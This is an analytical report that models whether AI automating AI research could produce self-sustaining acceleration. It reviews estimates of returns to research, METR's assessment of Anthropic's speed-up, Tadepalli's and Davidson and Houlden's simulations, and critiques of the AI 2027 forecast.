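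He argues that an AI agent can lower a model's error on a fixed test, but that a lower error does not always make the model more useful. He attributes over 90% of the difficulty of post-training to gaining the last 1 to 3% of performance without making the model worse at something else. The best researchers combine many ideas that each work at scale, which is a different skill from improving one number. On this view, AI agents would produce a growth spurt in the parts of research with clear scores.

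Lambert also doubts that a laboratory can make use of thousands of agents at once. One researcher can get a lot out of three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Agents built on the same model also tend to have the same ideas. He cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design about how work that cannot be divided limits the overall speedup. If 10% of a project has to go through one person, adding agents can speed it up at most tenfold. Four agents speed it up 3.1-fold, 40 agents 8.2-fold and 400 agents 9.8-fold.

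Lambert's remaining source of friction is organisational, because research leaders decide who gets compute and are unlikely to hand billions of dollars' worth of it to AI agents. He considers this a minor drag on progress, but an important one for anyone worried about losing control of the process.

Lambert's argument counts more strongly against an explosion than for linear growth. Friction lowers the feedback exponent p, and any value below 1 prevents self-sustaining acceleration. Linear growth with constant inputs requires p to fall to 0, and even then exponentially growing compute would make progress faster than linear. He does not estimate how large the losses from friction are. By November 2026, METR's time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, so growth on tasks with clear scores was exponential rather than linear. Lambert expected AI to do best on those tasks, so the figures are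 weaker evidence about research judgment.

The frictions could also be real and still allow a fast explosion. Suppose AI can do all the engineering in AI research but lacks the judgment of the best researchers, and that people working without AI would need five years to build a system with that judgment. If automated engineering made research five times as fast, building that system would take one year. That speed-up is well within the tenfold limit in the Amdahl's law example. The new system would then take over the work that had limited the previous one.

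Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* takes a position between the two. Standard models assume that every doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. In Jones's equation with λ = 0.5, a million times as many researchers would make progress a thousand times as fast. The article argues that this is implausible, because a laboratory can divide research into only so many useful tasks at once. It still says that automating research will probably cause a technological explosion, possibly after a delay.

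Much therefore depends on whether the share of work that only people can do keeps shrinking. Davidson and colleagues find that their result holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Under Amdahl's law, if the human share started at 10% and halved every year, the maximum speed-up would double every year, from 10-fold to 80-fold in three years. If the share stayed at 5%, research could never go more than 20 times as fast, however many chips and agents a laboratory bought.

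## Measuring capability and estimating the feedback

To estimate how strongly AI speeds up AI research, forecasters need measures of capability and research effort. Both measures are disputed, and the choice of capability measure can change which kind of growth the data show.

### The same progress on different scales

Chess programs are a simple example because they have a standard rating, Elo. Ignoring draws, a lead of 400 Elo points means odds of 10 to 1 of winning. As Ord explains, Elo is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, strength, defined so that the odds between two players equal the ratio of their strengths. A program that gained 400 points a year would therefore multiply its strength by ten each year.

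| Year | Strength | Elo points gained | Games won against the year-0 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 10 | 400 | 91% |
| 2 | 100 | 800 | 99% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 99.9% |

Strength grows exponentially, Elo grows linearly, and the win rate levels off. Ord criticises papers that describe progress in chess AI as merely linear, since progress is exponential when measured by strength, which is at least as natural a scale as Elo.

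If dA/dt = kA^p and B is the logarithm of A, then dB/dt = kA^(p−1). When p is 1, A grows exponentially and B linearly. When p is 0.5, A's yearly gains increase while B's shrink.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) resembles Elo. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 points, so a steady yearly gain in points corresponds to exponential growth in effective compute. METR measures time horizon in hours, so the same steady progress would normally appear as exponential growth. The dispute over fitting a logistic curve to the time horizon was partly about whether to measure errors in minutes or in logarithms.

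The time horizon also depends on the success rate that METR requires, and so does the measured advance over older models. Claude Opus 4.5's 4 hours 49 minutes was a record at a 50% success rate. At 80%, its horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

### What survives a change of scale

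Changing the scale does not change the ranking of models. It can change the feedback exponent p, but a quantity and its logarithm still go to infinity together. Ord extends this to any two measures he calls similar, meaning that neither can grow without limit unless the other does too. Strength and Elo are similar in this sense, but strength and win rate are not, because a win rate cannot exceed 100%.

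Ord's example of average time between mistakes shows that a measure of capability can become infinite after only a small improvement. A system that succeeds on 90% of tasks makes a mistake every 10 tasks on average. At 99% it makes one every 100 tasks, and at 99.9% one every 1,000. At 100% the average is infinite, although the success rate rose by only 0.1 percentage points in the last step. Ord compares this to the first mathematical description of a black hole, which had infinities at the black hole's edge and centre. Physicists later showed that the one at the edge came from the choice of coordinates, but the one at the centre did not.

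The strength of a feedback loop can also be independent of the scale used to measure capability. Suppose that 1% more efficiency raises capability by 2% and that 1% more capability raises research effort by 0.3%. The loop's strength is the product of these two elasticities, 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. Squaring the capability measure doubles the first elasticity to 4 and halves the second to 0.15, so their product is still 0.6.

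Erdil and colleagues suggest using Jones's equation with a scale on which exponentially growing research effort eventually produces exponential progress. In chess, this favours measuring efficiency (the computing time a program saves) over Elo. For the open-source engine Stockfish, they treat a gain of 99 Elo points as equivalent to doubling efficiency.

### Narrow and broad capability

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow from broad capability. Only narrow capability contributes to the feedback loop that improves algorithms, so this loop can accelerate while broad capability does not.

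Broad capability will also accelerate only if efficiency gains keep translating into broad skills. Suppose the total elasticity of the loop is 1.1, so the growth rate of efficiency rises, but each 1% gain in efficiency reduces the elasticity of broad capability with respect to efficiency by 0.2%. The difference between 1.1 and 0.2 is 0.9, which is below 1, so the growth rate of broad capability falls. This could happen if AI surpassed people at optimising code but lacked the data to learn other kinds of work.

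Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. They expect it in work that a computer can check, such as software, games and mathematics. It could still spread, for instance if a narrow system produced a method for models to learn from far fewer examples.

Most benchmarks consist of tasks with clear scores, so they are better at detecting a narrow acceleration than a broad one. A narrow measure is enough to forecast algorithmic efficiency, but a forecast that includes revenue requires a broad measure because customers pay for broad skills.

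### Estimating returns to research

When research effort and efficiency both grow exponentially, Jones's equation implies that r, the returns to research, equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If effort quadruples every year and efficiency doubles, r is 0.5.

Dividing growth rates can give a badly wrong estimate of r when growth is not steady. In the earlier example dA/dt = 500/A, r is 0.5 and research effort is constant. Efficiency still grows, so the division gives infinity. The division underestimates r just after effort starts growing faster. Suppose r is 1 and both effort and efficiency have been tripling every year. If effort suddenly starts to grow tenfold a year, efficiency at first still grows threefold a year, and the division gives 0.48.

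The best data come from Stockfish. Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and effort by 23%, which suggests an r of 2.4. But effort did not grow steadily, and fitting Jones's equation to the full record gives an r of 0.83, with λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48. If AI took over such research on a fixed set of chips, p would be 0.92, slightly too low for exponential growth.

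Other fields have much less data. For computer vision and reinforcement learning, Erdil and colleagues had only one average growth rate of efficiency per field. They started from a very wide range of possible values of r, centred on 1, and used each field's rate to narrow it. With a single data point per field, they could not test whether Jones's equation fits.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) extends the estimates to language models. One version measures research effort by the number of published papers. The other uses OpenAI's staff, which grew at a continuous rate of 0.85 a year, and its spending on compute, which grew at 1.3. With two-thirds of the weight on compute, effort grew at 1.15. Efficiency grew at 1.1, so r is about 0.96.

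| Field | Measure of research effort | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision | Authors of papers | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors of papers | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Language models | Papers | Between 1 and 3 | Wide |
| Language models | Staff and compute at OpenAI | 0.96 | 0.93 to 0.99 |

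The chess range is a 95% interval based on the standard error, and the vision and reinforcement learning ranges are 90% intervals. The range in the last row is misleadingly narrow because it reflects only Ho and Whitfill's uncertainty about compute's share of research spending, which they put between 59% and 75%.

None of these estimates settles whether r is above 1. Epoch AI gives the most weight to the chess estimate because it has the best data, but a chess engine is a poor stand-in for a language model. Forethought's Eth and Davidson are more optimistic, concluding from the empirical evidence that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

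The estimates for language models have further problems. Counting only papers about language leaves out borrowed ideas, such as the residual connections that came from computer vision. Counting only OpenAI's inputs leaves out academic research. Ho and Whitfill think academic inputs grew more slowly than the laboratories' inputs, so including them would raise r.

Correcting for scarce compute has a much larger effect, and it matters more than which field the data come from. If AI adds research labour while compute stays fixed, only the labour part of research effort grows. Ho and Whitfill therefore multiply r by labour's share, about a third, assuming that labour can partly replace compute. The estimate based on OpenAI's inputs falls from 0.96 to 0.32, and all their other central estimates also fall below 1.

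The condition r > 1 assumes that doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers a fixed set of chips can run, so even a precise estimate of r has to be for that kind of efficiency. The figures for chess engines are, because they measure efficiency in use. But those for vision and language models measure how much compute training takes, and those for reinforcement learning measure how many examples a system needs. Epoch AI therefore warns that 1 is not always the relevant threshold.

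Steady growth makes r easier to estimate but λ and β harder to estimate individually. If effort and efficiency both double every year, the data fit λ = β = 0.1 as well as λ = β = 1. This also makes it hard to measure the difference between λ and β, which determines how quickly growth accelerates.

### Efficiency gains that depend on scale

Researchers usually infer algorithmic efficiency from performance gains that increases in compute don't account for. If a model performs as well as one trained with three times the compute a year earlier, they conclude that efficiency has tripled. This method assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs.

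Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence against this from Hans Gundlach and co-authors, who found in 2025 that pretraining efficiency had improved by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 at the frontier. Over five years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by about 8 and the second by about 98, so no single number describes how much the algorithms improved.

An extreme example shows why this matters for self-improvement. Suppose capability equals training compute T multiplied by the smaller of T and algorithm quality A. With T at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing until the laboratory gets more compute. If real algorithms behaved like this, an AI that kept improving them on a fixed set of chips would soon stop becoming more capable.

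Efficiency growth measured while compute was increasing could therefore overstate what research would achieve on fixed compute. But past gains may reflect what laboratories were looking for, since they expected larger training runs and had little reason to search for algorithms that work best in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI with limited compute might shift its search and find such algorithms, as some academic groups do today.

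### The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues combined the available estimates to test whether AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration. Their condition is

(returns to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

They assume that research effort and efficiency both triple every year, which makes the returns to research 1. They use 6.5 for the effect of efficiency on capability, meaning that 1% more efficiency adds 0.065 ECI points. The remaining factor then has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional ECI point must make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to raise Anthropic's research productivity by about 15% to meet the condition.

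They estimate the actual effect from a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is ln(4)/16, or about 9% per point. The product of the three factors is then 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires.

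In a METR note, two of the authors, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, describe the calibration as "very loose" and as a first draft. They consider the effect of capability on algorithmic progress to be the most uncertain link. The table shows how the 9% changes under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Research gain per ECI point |
|---|---|
| Fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points | 9% |
| Twofold gain spread evenly over 16 points | 4% |
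| Fourfold gain in labour only, with labour a third of research | 3% |
| Fourfold gain, all in the last 8 points | 17% |

The twofold gain is the top of the range in METR's survey of technical workers. The third row matters because engineers who work four times as fast still have to wait for experiments. The last row is above the threshold. An average over 16 points can hide a recent rise, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is increasing.

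The fourfold figure is doubtful. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* reports a METR trial in which 16 experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, but believed it had made them 20% faster. They used early-2025 models, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current ones, but the misjudgement is a reason to distrust surveys. METR (2026) raised similar concerns about a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, including its small sample and the framing of its questions. The calibration also combines a survey about Claude Mythos Preview with the ECI score of a different model, Opus 4.8.

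The 15% threshold is also uncertain because it depends on how fast efficiency has grown, and Cunningham and colleagues list widely varying estimates of that growth. The next table keeps their other assumptions.

| Growth in efficiency | Returns to research | Required gain per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× a year (pretraining, small scale) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5× (pretraining, frontier scale) | 0.83 | 18% |
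| 3× (pretraining, used in the calibration) | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5× (all of training) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10× (all of training, 2026 estimate) | 2.10 | 7% |

With the tenfold estimate, a gain of 9% per point would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But that estimate is more recent, and research effort has probably grown faster than threefold a year since AI coding agents became common. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. That share must have started below 1%, so the effect of its growth on total research effort is unclear. Such rapid change also breaks the assumption of steady growth used to estimate the returns to research.

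The efficiency figures also rely on estimates of training compute, which Cunningham and colleagues call uncertain for models since 2024. If those estimates overstate compute growth, the figures understate efficiency growth. Suppose the estimates show compute growing 4.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold, but compute actually only doubled each year. The same progress then implies that efficiency grew almost sevenfold a year. With research effort still tripling, the returns to research would be 1.7 and the threshold would be 9%, about the same as the estimated gain.

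The factor of 6.5 could be too high. It comes from comparing the ECI scores of models trained with different amounts of compute, and newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms. If some of the gain attributed to compute came from better algorithms, the true factor is lower and the threshold is higher. A factor of 4, for example, would raise the threshold to 25%.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the research gain without surveys, which is to multiply the share of research spending used to run AI by the value of better AI relative to more AI. They cite work implying that a one-point rise in ECI is equivalent to running 15% to 30% more copies of the same model. Using the 30% figure, one ECI point would raise research by 15% only if running AI made up half of all research spending. There are no public data on the actual share, but it was probably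 far below half when they wrote. This method underestimates the gain if better models can do research that no number of weaker ones could.

More spending on AI research agents may also bring quickly diminishing returns. In a METR study that Cunningham and colleagues summarise, agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. This result is about running more AI, and a better model might keep finding improvements for longer.

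The calibration is reasonable evidence that, on average over the 16 points, feedback was too weak for self-sustaining acceleration. It is weaker evidence about the newest models, because the gain per point may have risen. It also leaves out the loop in which revenue buys more compute.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The strongest newer evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks studying internal data on training, compute and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR's overall estimate was a twofold speed-up, with a range of 1.3 to 3 after allowing for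 other uncertainties.

METR was confident that training compute had not started to grow faster. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though Infobae notes that this share is very uncertain. METR also said the estimated speed-up could be too high, because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow and because the index measures tasks that are easy to check. The finding is therefore mainly about narrow capability.

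If training compute kept growing at its old rate, algorithmic progress must have sped up by more than a factor of two. Suppose compute grew 4.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold, so effective compute grew 13.5-fold. Doubling that logarithmic growth rate means growth of about 180-fold a year. With compute still growing 4.5-fold, efficiency would have to grow about 40-fold a year, a logarithmic growth rate 3.4 times as high as before. This assumes that an index point still represents the same proportional increase in effective compute.

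thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. But feedback below the threshold can also double the pace of progress. If outside inputs keep growing at their old rates, feedback with a strength of 0.56 eventually multiplies the growth rate of capability by 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3. At 0.9 the factor is 10. Only at 1 or above does the growth rate keep rising without limit.

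A one-time improvement could also produce the acceleration. If λ is 0.5, tools that quadruple research effort will immediately double the growth rate of efficiency. If the tools then stopped improving, the growth rate would fall back as ideas got harder to find. METR's figure measures how much faster progress became over one year. Estimating r would also require knowing how much research effort rose and how quickly ideas were getting harder to find.

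Staff estimates of their own productivity do not fill this gap. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Taken literally, this doubling would exceed the 15% threshold if the new model scored less than about 4.5 points higher than Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

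Outsiders cannot check much of the analysis because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions as a way to avoid helping others go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he agreed AI is speeding up the company's research but said "it's hard to say exactly how much".

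## Which parameters change the forecasts most

How much a parameter changes a forecast depends on how far ahead the forecast extends. Suppose capability, A, starts at 1 and follows the power law dA/dt = kA^p. The baseline has k = 1 and p = 1, with no depreciation and no ceiling. Each of the other rows changes one of these settings.

| Change from the baseline | Years to double | Years to grow 1,000-fold |
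|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 6.9 |
| p = 0.8 | 0.74 | 14.9 |
| p = 1.2 | 0.65 | 3.7 |
| k = 0.8 | 0.87 | 8.6 |
| k = 1.2 | 0.58 | 5.8 |
| Depreciation of 10% a year | 0.77 | 7.7 |
| Ceiling of 10,000 | 0.69 | 7.0 |
| Ceiling of 1,100 | 0.69 | 9.3 |

Over one doubling, k matters most. Cutting k by 20% lengthens the time required by 25%, while cutting p by 20% lengthens it by only 7%. Over a thousandfold rise, the cut in p more than doubles the time required. The cut in k still adds 25%, because the time is inversely proportional to k whatever the size of the rise. The effect of p overtakes that of k between sixfold and ninefold growth.

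This comparison isolates the effect of p because A starts at 1, where A^p equals 1 for every p, so changing p doesn't change the initial growth rate. If the same stock were measured on a scale where it started at 10, raising p from 1 to 1.2 would also raise the initial growth rate by 58%. A test of p has to hold today's growth rate fixed to avoid mixing the effect of p with the effect of faster initial growth.

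Changing one number at a time can also hide interactions. Depreciation of 10% a year adds 11% to the thousandfold wait when p is 1, 7% when p is 1.2, and 35% when p is 0.8, where the wait rises from 14.9 to 20.1 years. To account for interactions, forecasters run Monte Carlo simulations, which solve the model many thousands of times, each time drawing a new random value for every uncertain input.

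### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli used such a simulation in October 2026 to ask whether AI progress could accelerate with chips and human researchers held fixed. His model starts from Jones's equation but separates two effects of raising the level of technology, A. The first is on efficiency, the research output per unit of compute on tasks AI can already do, which rises in proportion to A^η. The second is on capability, the share of research tasks AI can do. As capability grows, the share left to people falls in proportion to A^(−μ).

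Growth accelerates only if both of these numbers are above 1:

efficiency returns = λη/β

capability returns = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

As before, λ measures how well research effort adds up, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks and is below 1.

Suppose λ is 1, β is 0.5 and σ is 0.6. Then growth speeds up only if η is above 0.5 and μ is above 0.2, so each doubling of A must increase AI labour by at least 41% and cut the human share of tasks by at least 13%. If only efficiency improves fast enough, people doing the remaining tasks become the bottleneck. If only capability improves fast enough, AI can perform almost every task, but the limited AI labour from a fixed stock of chips is spread over all of them. The smaller of the two returns eventually determines whether growth speeds up.

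In this model, the share of tasks done by humans approaches zero but never reaches it. Progress can still accelerate if that share shrinks quickly enough.

### The data behind the two conditions

Neither η nor μ is directly observable, since A has no natural unit. Tadepalli therefore estimates the efficiency returns by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, as in the earlier estimates of r. He estimates that efficiency grows at a rate of 0.92 a year (about 2.5-fold) and research effort at 0.86 (about 2.4-fold), which gives returns of 1.07.

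The 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to an estimate based on the falling cost of running open models at a fixed score on a graduate-level science test, after removing the effect of better hardware. The other three estimates, two from training language models and one from computer vision, share the rest equally. Three of the four are between 0.9 and 1.2 a year. The fourth, which counts only improvements that help equally at every scale, is 0.09.

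Estimating capability returns requires counting automated tasks, but there is no public list of which AI research tasks AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons instead. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones, then estimates how research hours are spread over tasks of different lengths. On his central estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work left to people. After removing the part of horizon growth that came from more training compute, he gets capability returns of about 3.5.

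The 60% figure comes from only 96 tasks that people completed under timed conditions, and just 15 of those took longer than four hours. Fitting the same curve only to tasks longer than one hour lowers the figure to 30%. METR designed the tasks as tests, so their lengths may not resemble those of tasks in a laboratory's actual work.

The central estimates therefore satisfy both conditions, though the estimate for efficiency does so only narrowly. Lowering the efficiency returns by about 6% would prevent acceleration in the model. Tadepalli then varied all six inputs over 200,000 draws.

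| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so growth accelerates | 49% |
| Only capability improves fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7% |
| Neither does | 7% |

Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of draws. This result is more robust than the 49% figure because it doesn't depend on whether either value is above or below 1.

### How much each measurement would settle

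Variance-based sensitivity analysis measures how much of the uncertainty about a result would disappear if the true value of one input were known. Each draw scores 1 if growth accelerates and 0 if it does not. If growth accelerates in a share q of the draws, the variance of the score is q(1 − q), which is largest when q is a half and zero when growth accelerates in all draws or in none.

Suppose half the draws accelerate, so the variance of the outcome is 0.25. One input is equally likely to be high or low, and 80% of draws accelerate when it is high but only 20% when it is low. Once the input is known, the variance is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16, in either case. Learning the input therefore removes 0.09 of the 0.25, or 36%. This fraction is the input's first-order Sobol index.

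| Input | Central value | Range | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency, per year | 0.92 | 0.42 to 2.02 | 45% |
| Growth of research effort, per year | 0.86 | 0.64 to 1.15 | 11% |
| Spread of task lengths (tail index) | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 | 2% |
| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 | 2% |
| Software's share of time-horizon growth | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 | 1% |
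| Growth of time horizon, per year | 1.93 | 1.57 to 2.36 | 0% |

None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth accelerate, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Knowing the values of the other five inputs together would remove only 24% of the uncertainty, so Tadepalli concludes that better data on efficiency would be more useful than better data on everything else.

The percentages in the table add up to 61% because some of the uncertainty comes from combinations of inputs. For example, efficiency growth of 0.9 a year is enough if research effort grew at 0.7 but not if it grew at 1.1, so knowing only one of these numbers may not determine the result.

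An index also depends on the range an analyst chooses. Time-horizon growth scores zero partly because its range is narrow and partly because it affects only the capability returns, which are usually high enough already. The doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November 2026 would raise the central capability returns from 3.5 to about 4.1, but the efficiency returns would still be the limit. An input can therefore have a large effect on capability without affecting whether this threshold is crossed.

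### Why 49% is not a probability

The 49% figure is the share of draws from ranges Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence, and he says it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Other reasonable choices would change it. Leaving out the lowest of his four efficiency estimates, for example, would raise the share of draws meeting the efficiency condition from 56% to about 70%. Counting compute for experiments as part of research effort would lower the central efficiency returns to 0.80.

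He left experiment compute out of the model, although it could be one of the biggest obstacles. He also left out AI that chooses research directions better than any person, which could make an explosion more likely. Running more draws would not correct for either omission.

The yes-or-no score also treats weak and strong acceleration alike, counting each as one accelerating draw. Suppose λ is 1, efficiency is the limiting factor, and its growth starts at the recent rate of 0.92 a year. With returns of 1.07, the feedback exponent for efficiency is about 1.07 and the time to infinity is 17 years. With returns of 2, the time to infinity is about two years.

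### How much progress would fit into a year

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden had asked about size and speed in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their simulation begins when AI has just taken over all AI research. Each human researcher gives way to 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, while the stock of chips stays fixed. Software progress follows Jones's equation with labour and compute as inputs, and each doubling of software takes

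2^(β − λα)

times as long as the one before, where α is the weight of labour in research. Their central values of 0.6 for λ, 0.5 for α and 0.25 for β make each doubling about 3% shorter than the last, equivalent to a feedback exponent p of 1.05. The returns to research, λα/β, are 1.2. They then fall by a constant amount with each doubling and reach zero at a ceiling.

The results are measured in years of AI progress at the recent pace. In the model, half of that progress comes from software and half from compute. Only software improves in the simulation, so three years of progress requires six years' worth of software gains.

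| Amount of progress | Chance of fitting into one year | Chance of fitting into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

Davidson and Houlden attribute these results mainly to three parameters: the initial speed-up when AI takes over, the returns to research, and the distance to the ceiling. A fourth, the gain from adding researchers in parallel (λα), matters less. Varying one parameter at a time in their equations, with the others held at their central values, shows roughly how much each matters. With all four at their central values, the first year brings about 4.4 years of progress.

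| Parameter | Low, central and high values | First-year progress at the low value | First-year progress at the high value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2, 8, 32 | 1.1 years | 6.7 years |
| Returns to research | 0.4, 1.2, 3.6 | 1.0 year | 11 years (the ceiling) |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of progress | 6, 11, 16 | 3.4 years | 5.2 years |
| Gain from parallel researchers | 0.15, 0.3, 0.6 | 4.3 years | 4.6 years |

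The returns to research change the forecasts most, followed by the initial speed-up. The distance to the ceiling matters less in a typical run because progress slows once the returns fall below 1, well before it reaches the ceiling. But the ceiling can rule out extreme outcomes, because a run can't fit 10 years of progress into one year if the ceiling is only 6 years of progress away.

Changing the structure of the model made less difference. When Davidson and Houlden added the time needed to retrain models, the chance of 10 years of AI progress in one year rose only from 17% to 19%. The chance rose to 32% in a version where AI speeds up research gradually before taking it over. They attributed that rise to the higher returns and more distant ceiling they had assumed for the earlier starting point.

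### Guesses inside the parameters

The central value of 1.2 for the returns to research is the end of a chain of adjustments.

| Step | Returns afterwards |
|---|---|
| Data from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Add the gains from more capable models | 2.8 |
| Add improvements made after pretraining | 4 |
| Allow for experiment compute that stops growing | 3 |
| Allow for hardware that stops growing in scale | 1.7 |
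| Allow for easy improvements that run out before full automation | 1.2 |

Most of these adjustments are easy to defend in direction but not in size. Several are judgements, and they are large compared with the distance between 1.2 and the threshold of 1. Stopping one step earlier, at 1.7, would nearly double the first year's progress, to about eight years' worth.

The estimate of the initial speed-up also mixes evidence with opinion. Five AI researchers, asked directly, gave answers that imply software progress about 10 times as fast as before. Their separate estimates for each source of the gain implied 28 times, and a simple economic model gave 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a central value of 8 because weaker AI would already have made some of the easy improvements.

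The ceiling is the least certain parameter. They estimate that training the first AI able to automate research would take 100 to a million times as much computation as a person uses in a lifetime of learning. They then list ways AI learning could become more efficient than a person's, such as better data, fewer physical constraints and direct communication between copies. Multiplying their guesses gives a further gain of 10⁴ to 10¹⁴, and they lower the top figure to 10¹⁰ to avoid counting some gains twice.

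Critics objected that if better data could make learning up to 300 times as efficient, nothing in the argument rules out 3,000 times. They also worried that a simulation with precise-looking percentages would make readers forget how little evidence went into it.

Davidson agreed that the estimates of the ceiling were especially speculative and that a wider range would be reasonable. He raised the top of the range for gains beyond human learning from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁶ and reran the model. The chance of three years of progress in one barely changed, while the chance of ten years in one rose by about 10 percentage points. He defended the simulation because, unlike a bare guess, it lets other people change an assumption and see how the forecast changes.

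His reply convincingly defends writing down the equations, but it gives less support to the 20% chance of extreme growth, which depends on the guess about the ceiling. The 60% figure depends less on that guess, though it still depends on the returns and the initial speed-up.

### The curve behind the AI 2027 forecast

The AI Futures Project published the AI 2027 scenario in April 2025 with a simulation of when AI would match the best human coders. One of the simulation's two methods extrapolated METR's time horizon. It started from 15-minute tasks, which the best AI could complete 80% of the time, and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months. The forecasters gave about 40% weight to an exponential curve and another 40% to a faster one, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

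A curve of the second kind, which is the power law again with p at about 1.15, reaches infinity after 4.5/0.1, or 45 months. titotal pointed out in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that this date depends only on the initial doubling time and the 10% by which each doubling time shrinks. Even if AI started with a horizon of a nanosecond and needed one of a trillion years, the curve would get there before the end of 2029.

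One of the two main forecasters set the horizon a superhuman coder would need at a month and a half of work, and the other set it at ten years. The table shows how long each curve takes to reach those horizons from 15 minutes, before any adjustment for AI's help with research.

| Required horizon | Exponential | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work (about 250 hours) | 45 months | 29 months |
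| 10 years of work (about 20,000 hours) | 73 months | 37 months |

An 80-fold disagreement about the target changes the forecast date by 28 months on the exponential curve but by only 8 months on the other curve. A reader of the full simulation started it at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, which is 60 billion times lower. The most likely date for superhuman coders was still 2026, though the median moved to 2035.

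The original simulation also fixed this parameter at 10%, so its range of dates left out uncertainty about the parameter that mattered most. The forecasters argued for a faster-than-exponential curve on the grounds that progress had recently sped up and that going from one-month to two-month tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. Even if both points are right, many curves are faster than exponential, and neither point is a reason to choose this one or the figure of 10%.

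Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, checked the critique for factual errors before publication. He accepted some of its points and agreed to remove an argument about the shrinking delay between training and release. Titotal had shown that the shrinking delay would, if anything, make the true trend slower. A revised version of the simulation let the 10% vary. Lifland still disagreed with titotal about method, and the AI Futures Project still prefers a faster-than-exponential curve. It argues that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, at which point the horizon is infinite.

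That is a reason to expect the curve to bend upwards at some point, but not to expect it by 2029. FutureSearch, a forecasting group that contributed to AI 2027, expected the scenario's developments to come much later because it thought the scenario might underestimate how much real-world experiments slow research. These experiments can take weeks, months or years.

### The AI Futures Project's revised model

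The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the old simulation in December 2025. Its central forecast for superhuman coders was December 2031, about five years later than the old method's forecast with a faster-than-exponential curve. Very little of this delay came from new data about AI.

| Source of the delay | Approximate effect |
|---|---|
| Weaker effect of AI on research before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
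| New parameter values, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Compute for experiments included as an input | 1 year |

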